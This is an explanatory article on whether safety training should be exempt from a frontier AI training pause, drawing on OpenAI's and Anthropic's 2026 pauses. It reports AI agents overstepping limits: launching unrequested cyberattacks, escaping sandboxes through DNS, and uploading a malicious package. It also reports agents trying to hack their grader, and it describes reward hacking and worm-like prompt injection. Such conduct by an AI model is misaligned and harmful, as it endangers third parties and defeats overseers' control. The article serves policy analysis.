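# Whether Safety and Alignment Training Should Be Exempt from a Pause on Frontier AI Training

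## What a training pause stops, and what counts as safety training

A frontier training pause is a halt, voluntary or imposed, to training that would make the most capable AI models more capable. Its advocates usually want to give safety work time to catch up, but much safety work is itself training. For example, a developer that wants its model to stop helping people break into computer networks would ordinarily train it further. Anyone designing a pause therefore has to decide whether to include a safety exemption, a rule that lets safety training or safety research continue during the pause.

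Safety training happens throughout nearly the whole process of making a model. It has no separate stage that a developer could continue while pausing the others, so this section describes the process first.

### How developers make a frontier model

Work on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins with pre-training. The developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and code, and the model learns to predict what comes next. After each prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pre-training is usually the largest stage and the source of most of the model's knowledge. At this point the model continues text rather than acting as an assistant. Given a question, it may well respond with five more, because pages that open with a question often continue that way.

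Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model behaves and what it can do. Often, the developer first collects examples of good answers, written by people or by other models, and trains the model to imitate them. The model is still trained to predict the next piece of text, but the text is now made up of the kind of conversations the developer wants.

The next stage is preference training, which uses judgements by people or AI systems about which of two answers is better. It makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones and less likely to produce answers like the rejected ones. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses people's judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. The reward model can then rate far more answers than people could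 read. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls the technique well established but notes that the human feedback behind it can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. RLHF is one form of RL, with a reward model as the scorer. In other forms, the scorer can be a simple program that checks whether the model's code passes its tests or whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. Developers rely heavily on this second kind of RL to train models to work through long problems and operate software on their own. Post-training can therefore add new abilities as well as improve behaviour, so a pause that covered only pre-training would still let developers make models more capable.

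Safety training is any training whose stated aim is to make a model less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as intended. One common form of safety training is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can do this by imitation (using harmful requests paired with polite refusals), preference training or reinforcement learning. Another common form is harmlessness tuning, which is preference training in which judges mark the less harmful answer as better.

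Safety and alignment training involve more than teaching a model to refuse more often. OpenAI says its refusal training teaches models to refuse or safely answer requests that would enable clear cyber abuse, while staying as helpful as possible to defenders and students (Security Boulevard, *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk*, 2025). A question about how a piece of malicious software spreads could come from an attacker or a defender. The model has to learn which requests to answer fully, so its training data needs full answers as well as refusals.

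Some safety work is part of preparing for pre-training, such as removing harmful material from the data. Bengio and colleagues report that this filtering shows promise, apparently more against complex abilities such as help with weapon development than against simple ones such as writing offensive text, though no developer can be sure of catching everything in such large datasets. Filtering protects a model only if someone pre-trains it on the filtered data, so a safety exemption that let developers use filtered data would also have to allow the pre-training run.

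### Three kinds of work an exemption could cover

People who argue about exempting "safety training" often have different activities in mind. Three cases are worth keeping apart.

One kind of safety training repairs a model already in use. If attackers find a new form of prompt injection, an input built to get around the model's safeguards, the usual training remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer gathers or invents attacks that work, trains the model to resist them, and releases the corrected version. Developers continue to need such repairs. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that crowd-sourced such attacks and collected more than 60,000 successful ones, and they found that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time against models released up to mid-2025. A developer can also put filters and monitors around a model without changing its weights, and a pause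 on frontier training would not affect these measures.

Another case is the safety training of a new model not yet released. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this training for the company's most capable models. OpenAI was improving its reward models to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and trying to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer intended (for example, a coding model might edit the tests instead of fixing the program). It applied these techniques within its RL runs, across more stages of training than before. An exemption would therefore have to either let the whole run continue or require the developer to run the safety part separately. Separate safety training might not work, because a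 model can hardly learn not to cheat on difficult tasks without attempting them.

The remaining case is safety research that trains experimental models nobody means to release. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a narrow set of data) to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice in response to prompts on entirely different subjects. This is useful evidence about how bad behaviour spreads from a narrow source, but the researchers deliberately made the models worse to get it. An exemption for safety research would cover this experiment, but an exemption only for training that makes a model less likely to cause harm would not.

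Some safety research needs no exemption from a training pause. Interpretability research, which studies what models learn and why they behave as they do, can use existing models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this understanding is highly relevant to safety because standard measures, including safety-oriented RLHF, are not robust to sophisticated failures such as a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. If they are right, valuable safety work could continue during a pause without an exemption. The dispute is about safety work that has to change a model's weights.

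### The 2023 open letter

The question first reached a wide public, in rough form, through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

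The signatories also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. They wanted developers to refocus their research in that time on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". The signatories said explicitly that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) likewise said that the call did not imply a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market.

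The letter contains no explicit safety exemption, but its terms largely settle the three cases. Developers could continue to repair GPT-4, as the signatories urged them to do. They could also run experiments on models no more powerful than GPT-4. Safety training of a new, more powerful model would stop along with all its other training, because the pause applied to models based on their power, regardless of the training's purpose.

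This solution is neat, but the first item on the signatories' list, accuracy, exposes a weakness. Most people would consider a more accurate model more capable, and the letter doesn't define how far a developer could improve GPT-4 before it became a system more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's FAQ offered a partial answer: most researchers at the time considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

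Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later raised a different objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He considered the models of that period too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought the models had become an excellent source of lessons, and he argued for pacing, which means slowing capability development without halting training. He still opposes a pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

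### Where the line of a pause falls

How much an exemption matters depends on which training the pause stops. A pause on pre-training alone is simple to state and covers the biggest runs, and safety training would need hardly any exemption from it. But it would also allow all other post-training, so a developer with a newly pre-trained model could spend the whole pause on RL for coding or mathematics and end it with a far more capable model.

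A pause on all training of frontier models would close that gap, but it would also leave the models that people use every day as they were when the pause began, with their known faults. If someone found a new attack in the second week of a six-month pause, the developer could respond only with filters and monitors, or by withdrawing the model.

A threshold of computation is a possible compromise, but its effect depends on whether each training run is counted separately or added to the model's earlier training. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a run is the total number it uses. A repair to a released model may need only a tiny fraction of the operations used in its pre-training, so on its own it would fall far below any plausible threshold. If it is added to all the computation the developer has already used on that model, the total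 exceeds the threshold. Counting each run separately avoids this problem, but it would let a developer stay below the threshold by splitting a large programme of RL into many small runs.

| | Pause on pre-training only | Pause on all training of frontier models | Pause on runs above a FLOP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of a model in use | Continues | Stops | Continues if each run counts alone; stops if earlier training counts too |
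| Safety training of a new model | Continues once pre-training is complete | Stops | Depends on the size of the run and the counting rule |
| Experiments that train models | Continue on existing models | Continue only on models below the frontier | Continue if small; otherwise as for repairs |
| RL that adds capability | Continues | Stops | Continues in runs small enough to escape the threshold |

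Leading laboratories partially paused their work in 2026. In September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Anthropic delayed only the pre-training of its next model, until January 2027 at the earliest, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

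A pause on pre-training alone lets post-training continue. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and would now spend the time and computing power on post-training them, as part of its normal cycle. The commenter had no evidence for this, but a deliberate pause and a routine break in pre-training would look much the same from outside, and an outsider would need to know what the post-training was for.

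### The positions and what divides them

Supporters of a full exemption would let safety training and safety research continue in all three cases, because a pause is meant to provide time for this work. Opponents of any exemption would stop safety training too, because they expect it either to make models more capable or to be used to disguise training that does. Supporters of a limited exemption would allow some of this work, such as repairs to released models or small experiments, within bounds that an outsider could check.

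Much of the disagreement is over whether safety training also makes models more capable, and by how much. The parties also disagree about whether an auditor could tell safety work from capability research, which aims to make models able to do more, or whether developers could evade the pause by relabelling capability research as safety work. They also differ widely on how valuable the safety work that a pause would make room for is, and therefore on how much risk of abuse is acceptable in an exemption.

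## The case for exempting safety training, and what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

A pause postpones the next generation of models but doesn't by itself make that generation safer. Governments could use the time to write laws, and companies could use it to secure their computers. But if nobody could work on how models behave, developers would resume training with much the same safety methods as before. Supporters of a full exemption see work on model behavior as the main reason to pause.

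### What the extra time is for

Amodei's objection to the 2023 open letter, that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, contains a short version of this argument. By September 2026 he thought there was a good answer. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers used the time to advance alignment. Most alignment work involves studying and training current models.

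Amodei wants pacing rather than a pause, though, so he is not asking for an exemption. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible.

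Even supporting pacing was a change of mind for Amodei. In January he had argued that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, since autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The other reason was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

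Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the argument at greater length in an essay on what he calls capability restraint, the deliberate slowing or stopping of AI development. He argues that safety progress takes time, and that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next is safe, they will eventually build something that destroys or disempowers humanity. Restraint would give them that time. In his view, a workable system of restraint has to block dangerous development, approve development that has become safe enough, and allow the research needed to make dangerous development safe. Carlsmith describes allowing "actual alignment research on actual AI systems" as the key goal. He includes research that AI systems carry out themselves, because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow.

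One of Carlsmith's reasons is that a pause may not last. He doubts that a complete ban could survive for decades, because many actors could develop AI unsafely, new political leaders could take a country out of an agreement, and it is hard to verify that nobody is working on better algorithms. If a pause is likely to end before anyone is ready, the work done during it matters a great deal.

He also considers the harm done by delay. While the world waits for safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), people die who might have lived with its help, and civilisation remains exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A year's delay is worthwhile only if the reduction in risk from AI outweighs these harms.

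A little algebra makes the comparison clearer. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, *r* the amount by which a year of waiting lowers that chance, and *b* the chance that something else goes fatally wrong during the year. Assume, as Carlsmith does for the sake of argument, that safe superintelligence would remove these other dangers completely. Building now succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting a year and then building succeeds with probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *p* + *r*). Waiting is therefore better when

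*r* > *b*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *b*).

Carlsmith puts *b* at about 0.75% a year for the death of an individual and 0.1% for an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If *p* were 20%, waiting would be worthwhile for the individual if it cut the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points a year. For civilisation, the threshold would be below 0.1 percentage points a year. Carlsmith himself estimates that a cut of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year would be enough, and he thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years.

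If a pause stopped all safety work, *r* would fall towards zero and *b* would stay the same, so on this model each year of delay would do more harm than good. This is a serious argument against stopping all safety work, but a weaker one for exempting safety *training* in particular, because *r* also depends on work that changes no model's weights, such as interpretability research and better security. The inequality supports an exemption for training only to the extent that training lowers the risk further than the other work could alone. Estimates of that contribution depend on models of how safety research makes progress, which differ widely.

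### Current models, computing power and repairs

Supporters of an exemption say that safety research gains a lot from access to capable models, because many failures appear only in them. For example, nobody could have studied a swarm of agents attacking its own grader in a model too weak to run as an agent. *The Checklist*, an older essay by an Anthropic researcher on what success at AI safety would involve, argues that Anthropic's ability to do its safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. The company would lose most of its chance to contribute if it ran short of computing power or a pre-training run failed. The essay concludes that staying close to the frontier, subject to strict safety constraints, is perhaps Anthropic's top priority until AI can automate large parts of research.

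This reasoning applies better to a company in a race than to a general pause. A company that stops alone will soon be studying outdated models. If every company stops, the models that exist when the pause begins will remain the best models to study until it ends. Safety researchers would still need access to those models and enough computing power to train variants of them, but they would not need a new pre-training run to keep up.

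Repairs to models in use are a simpler case, since a pause on training does not stop anyone from attacking those models. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI announced its second training pause of the year, it also published research on a new kind of prompt injection that spreads like a computer worm. An AI agent that falls for the malicious text includes it in its own output, where it can take over the next agent that reads it. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, OpenAI found the attack in simulations where models played attacker and defender, and observed no real-world effects. The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. If such an attack began to spread among agents in daily use, their developer would want to train them immediately to resist it.

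Carlsmith acknowledges that someone who thinks alignment research on anything like today's AI is hopeless, or who fears it will lead to capability breakthroughs, could reasonably forbid it during a pause. Humanity might then give up on advanced AI, or first find ways to enhance human abilities and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. He replies that even enhanced researchers would eventually have to work on actual AI systems, and would then face the same difficulties.

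Carlsmith more readily concedes that international restraint tends to concentrate power over AI, especially when it leaves room for safety research and later approval. Unlike a complete ban, which treats everyone alike, an exemption requires someone to decide which laboratories may keep working with dangerous models, and those laboratories gain experience that others cannot. He still thinks restraint should probably allow for safety research and later approval.

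He prefers restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer has to meet before moving on. He doesn't picture a single pause in which researchers solve alignment and the race then resumes. Under the system he prefers, developers do safety training and testing to earn permission for the next step. OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 worked somewhat like this, although OpenAI set the standards itself and decided when it had met them.

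### OpenAI's August slowdown

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. Security was a main reason for the pause. The Hugging Face incident had shown that agents could break out of the environments where OpenAI trained and tested them. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities.

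OpenAI described the slowdown in a post on August 18. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined these workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold when it published the post. It continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead.

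These smaller runs are the best example from 2026 of the work that supporters of an exemption have in mind. OpenAI wanted evidence that its largest run would produce a well-behaved model, and it sought some of that evidence through training, which a ban on all training would have prohibited. But small runs also help a developer prepare a large one in ways unrelated to safety, such as by showing which tasks and settings improve performance fastest. OpenAI's post doesn't state the size of the runs or what they taught the models, so readers cannot tell how much the runs helped in these other ways.

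OpenAI required stronger isolation for any workload that ran code written by a model. Many workloads, including some of Astra's training and evaluation, had to wait until engineers moved them to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI did not announce a formal exemption for safety work, but it gave safety and alignment workloads priority in the move, so they could resume earlier than other research. They still had to stop if their environment was not secure.

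This order makes sense for a pause about security. Whether an agent can escape depends on its abilities and environment, and little on the purpose of its training. A model learning to be honest about failed coding tasks needs somewhere to run code, just like a model learning to code better, and either could escape if that environment has a security flaw. An exemption based only on purpose would have let the honesty training continue in an environment OpenAI had just found unsafe. Advocates of exempting safety training therefore have to accept a security condition, but they can do so without giving up much.

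Safety work in this period also took a good deal of computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring system used detectors that inspected the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passed suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. A pause that restricted computing power, rather than particular kinds of training, would have to leave enough for such systems.

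Another doubt concerned the people who would do the work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and a former leader of AI safety teams. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that still more researchers would have left without the pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. In any case, two weeks was long enough to strengthen environments and extend monitoring, but hardly long enough to start and finish new alignment research.

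### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite its changes, OpenAI stopped training its newest models again in September. The pause followed what *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) described as another escape from a secure "sandbox", an isolated environment for running code. The agent was working on an information-retrieval task on September 20. According to 北京商报, it first used its built-in search tool and tried unsuccessfully to reach search engines directly. It then found that the sandbox did not properly filter requests to DNS, the internet's address system, and used them to contact a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three.

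Unlike the August pause, this one also covered evaluation and tool use, and 北京商报 mentions no exception for alignment work. OpenAI's plans for afterwards are more relevant to an exemption. It decided not to restart the run in which the escape happened, even though the reward in that run already penalised such behaviour, and planned to begin a new run with additional alignment measures.

So when safety training failed, OpenAI used more safety training in a new run. This supports the claim that developers cannot fix some alignment problems without training. It also shows that an exemption might have to allow more than safety training, since the new run would presumably also teach the model to perform its tasks.

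A few days later, news emerged about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had completed enough training for OpenAI to plan its release. During testing, OpenAI's researchers found risks serious enough to stop the launch, according to Moveable Feed's newsletter commentary *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026). The commentary called the decision one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour.

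In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. There appears to be no public account of the work between GPT-6.1 Astra and this model. OpenAI may have spent a month or two giving GPT-6.1 Astra more safety training after it failed its safety tests, and released a better-behaved version as a result. That would be a success for safety training. But OpenAI could instead have gone back to an earlier version and repeated the later stages differently, or built GPT-6.2 Astra largely from a separate run that was already under way. It could also have made the model more capable at the same time.

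The episode shows that a developer will hold back a model for safety reasons, but it is not evidence of what safety training achieves when other training stops.

### Anthropic's partial pause and delayed pre-training

Anthropic had incidents too. Over July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which its models had got out of a test environment. 北京商报 reports that an outside partner had misconfigured the network isolation, and that the models reached real servers and, in one instance, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Anthropic froze the configuration of some of its RL training environments and paused non-essential training.

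The word "non-essential" left Anthropic free to treat safety training, or even the training of its next product, as essential, and the newspaper does not say where the company drew the line. Not every measure reported at the time came out of the review. 北京商报 presents moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work as part of the response, but Fortune (2026) reported at the start of September that Anthropic had begun moving them in April. The company had also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

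Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that such temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across all the leading companies, and serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing. His complaint also applies to the exemption, because a company that decides for itself what to stop also decides what to exempt, without having to tell anyone.

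In the passage of the November essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would review its progress by January and could extend the delay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

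Smaller internal research continued during the delay, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), which summarises other news reports. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, but a company can still train a model or use it internally while holding back its release. Safety training needed no exemption from either measure, because Anthropic had not stopped the kinds of work it belongs to.

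EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It planned to move more than 100 others, including several of the most senior leaders of its capabilities teams. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) also describes the larger transfer as a plan, but AiSeek reports that more than 100 people are already moving. It is unclear how many of them will work on alignment and how many on protecting model weights from theft. Much of the security work was ordinary engineering, such as replacing outside software with Anthropic's own code, and involved no model training.

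Anthropic came closest to a formal safety exemption in a separate measure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company would wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. EconoTimes adds that safety, security and alignment work may continue during the wait. Anthropic calls the measure an experiment. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to slow recursive self-improvement.

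The waiting period restricts how researchers use a new model, not training itself. But its exemption works the way supporters of a full exemption want a pause to work. Capability research stops, safety research continues, and work is classified by its purpose. A researcher could ask the new model to find flaws in a reward model on the first day, but would have to wait two weeks before asking it to design a more efficient training method. Some requests will be harder to classify, because a better reward model may also make RL more effective. Amodei's plan for checking such commitments relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly an employee's access. They would examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators.

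OpenAI took a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher's account of a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They published the post a few hours after Amodei's essay, and they too rejected a general halt. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI, though with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither company, then, has adopted the position that this argument for an exemption assumes, in which all capability training stops while safety training continues.

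### Filling a pause with other work

One objection to the way Anthropic arranged its delay is that a company that stops one stage of development can move its people and computers to another. During six weeks without pre-training, it could do more RL, test new designs on a small scale, or look for algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. When pre-training begins, it will benefit from what the company has learned.

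The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate this effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. On these estimates, the delay barely changes the date that matters most for safety, because research and development continue during it.

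The group estimates much longer delays from the waiting period. If developers observed a 14-day wait while AI increasingly takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delay would grow to about two months for full research automation and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. The two measures are not quite comparable, because the pre-training delay happens once and the wait would apply to each new model. Still, the estimates suggest that slowing the use of AI in research delays dangerous capabilities more than postponing one large run does.

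These figures come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, so the exact number of days deserves little trust. Lifland is also not neutral, since he and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and think that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. But the main point does not depend on their model, because as long as algorithms keep improving, starting a run six weeks late will delay the resulting capabilities by less than six weeks.

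Amodei, by contrast, calls the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different effects of the delay. Six weeks can take away a good part of Anthropic's lead over a competitor but barely change when somebody first builds a dangerous model, particularly if that competitor keeps training.

The better reply to the objection is that Anthropic had other purposes. It wanted to make the new model's weights harder to steal, which is best done before the weights exist. Better protection in January would be worth having even if the delay didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. The same is true of alignment methods that have to be in place when pre-training starts, such as data filtering. Lifland's wording leaves room for these benefits, since he assesses the delay specifically as a way of postponing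 capabilities.

This reply works for security, but only partly for alignment. If capability research continues at full speed for six weeks, alignment researchers and the capability researchers they are trying to keep up with both gain six weeks. The transfer of staff could change the balance between them, and may matter more than the delay. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter wondered whether the pause was just a gap in the normal cycle. Another pointed to the transfers as evidence that Anthropic was making a real sacrifice. A third thought that somebody inside Anthropic would expose it if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead.

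A safety exemption would similarly allow developers to keep working during a pause, and its supporters want them to spend that time on safety. But if the exempted training also makes models more capable, the pause could lose most of its effect, even if every developer uses the exemption in good faith.

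## The case for stopping safety training too

The simplest way to avoid that loss is to exempt nothing. Developers would stop refusal training and alignment experiments along with RL for coding, and later resume them all together. People who find safety training useful can still favour this rule, because they think a pause only works if outsiders can check it, and that outsiders can find out whether a company is training a model far more easily than they can find out why.

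### A pause with one thing to check

The plainest version appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first of its four options for slowing American AI companies by law is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use their computing power only for external inference, which means running models for customers, and to leave any other computers idle.

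If the pause covered safety training too, an auditor would mainly need to check whether each computing cluster was serving outside customers. A company using a cluster to train a model would be breaking the rule, whatever the purpose of the training. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such a pause with essentially no preparation. It suggests that if penalties were harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce the rule, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies. A simple rule would also make violations easier for whistleblowers to recognize, because an engineer will usually know that a cluster is training something but may not know whether an experiment described as safety research really is safety research.

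During a pause on all training, a company could let another firm run its models, nominally as a customer, and take back the output to train on after the pause. It could also save its customers' conversations for the same purpose. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Companies might still generate training data ahead of time, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, but no company could train a frontier model.

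The group means this pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. If catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough off, it might skip the pause. It would like even a pause to reserve some computing power for safety, if possible, and a later option does so. The simplest version doesn't exempt safety work because companies know much more about their research than regulators do, and because most research probably mixes safety and capability work.

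Rules based on the size of training runs are also easy to check. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue for a compute threshold because regulators can measure compute objectively and act before a dangerous model exists. They reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because such tests can miss unknown failures, and they consider other hardware measurements, such as data transfer speed between processors, too complex and variable. A training run's purpose would surely be harder to measure than any of these. They also describe enforcing limits with a tamper-proof cap on operations, built into the hardware. Such a cap would stop a long alignment run at the same point as any other, though they concede that not all of the enforcement mechanisms they describe are ready for use.

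### What an exemption rewards

An exemption for safety training would be especially valuable to developers during a pause, because they would have no other way to improve their models through training. A company that used the exemption strictly for safety could fall behind a competitor that interpreted it loosely. The competitor would not have to lie. It could choose, from several honest safety projects, the ones most likely to improve its models in other ways. For example, training a coding agent to report its mistakes accurately also gives it practice at finding them.

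Companies could also influence how governments write the exemption. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post seeking support for the campaign group PauseAI, a user called Tsvi passed on a worry from a group chat. AI companies might set up a sham self-regulatory body and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research to allow. They could then win a treaty exception for their own "safety research" while everyone else had to stop. The comment cites the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the American public from railway companies but may have been used by them to suppress competition.

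People in the chat offered this as a reason not to build a mass movement against AI, but Tsvi did not find it a convincing reason. It is a better argument about how to write a treaty. If the treaty has no exception for safety research, companies cannot exploit one, although they could still lobby for one later.

A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend to those who have to obey it. If a training run is too dangerous for a hospital or an army to carry out, officials would struggle to explain why an AI company may carry it out by saying the purpose is safety.

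### How preference training reached the market

The argument also rests on history, because preference training began largely as safety research. Paul Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he believed the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge a model's actions and train it to do what they rated highly. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere, including Amodei, tested the idea on Atari games and simulated robots. People chose the better of two short clips, and the method worked even though they judged less than 1% of what the systems did.

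The researchers then had a safety reason to want better language models, since people can't teach a model much about values if it can barely hold a conversation. Christiano tried a language version of RLHF in mid-2017, but the results were not promising enough to expand the work. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences. His team helped build GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and then GPT-3, with 175 billion. Meanwhile, other safety researchers at OpenAI applied RLHF to language models and improved it until it seemed ready for products. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

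Christiano published his defence that same month. He argued that researchers can make little progress on the harder problems of alignment until someone has implemented basic solutions. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use many of the same components. As for the harm, he thought that RLHF still mattered little to companies' profits, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thought that keeping models less useful could backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then develop it more abruptly.

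In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka said that ChatGPT's success had already refuted much of this. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and he estimated that it had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over this than imitation did. If he is right, RLHF helped to sell chatbots partly because it made them safer, and an auditor could not have approved the safety benefit without also approving the commercial one.

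Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He said that comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, showed a real but modest difference. This evidence is imperfect because OpenAI may have trained the two on different data, and average quality is a poor guide to how often a chatbot will embarrass its owner. Habryka countered with Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023, which behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. He took it as a sign of what companies would get without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was only an outsider's guess, and one reply attributed the behaviour to poor training.

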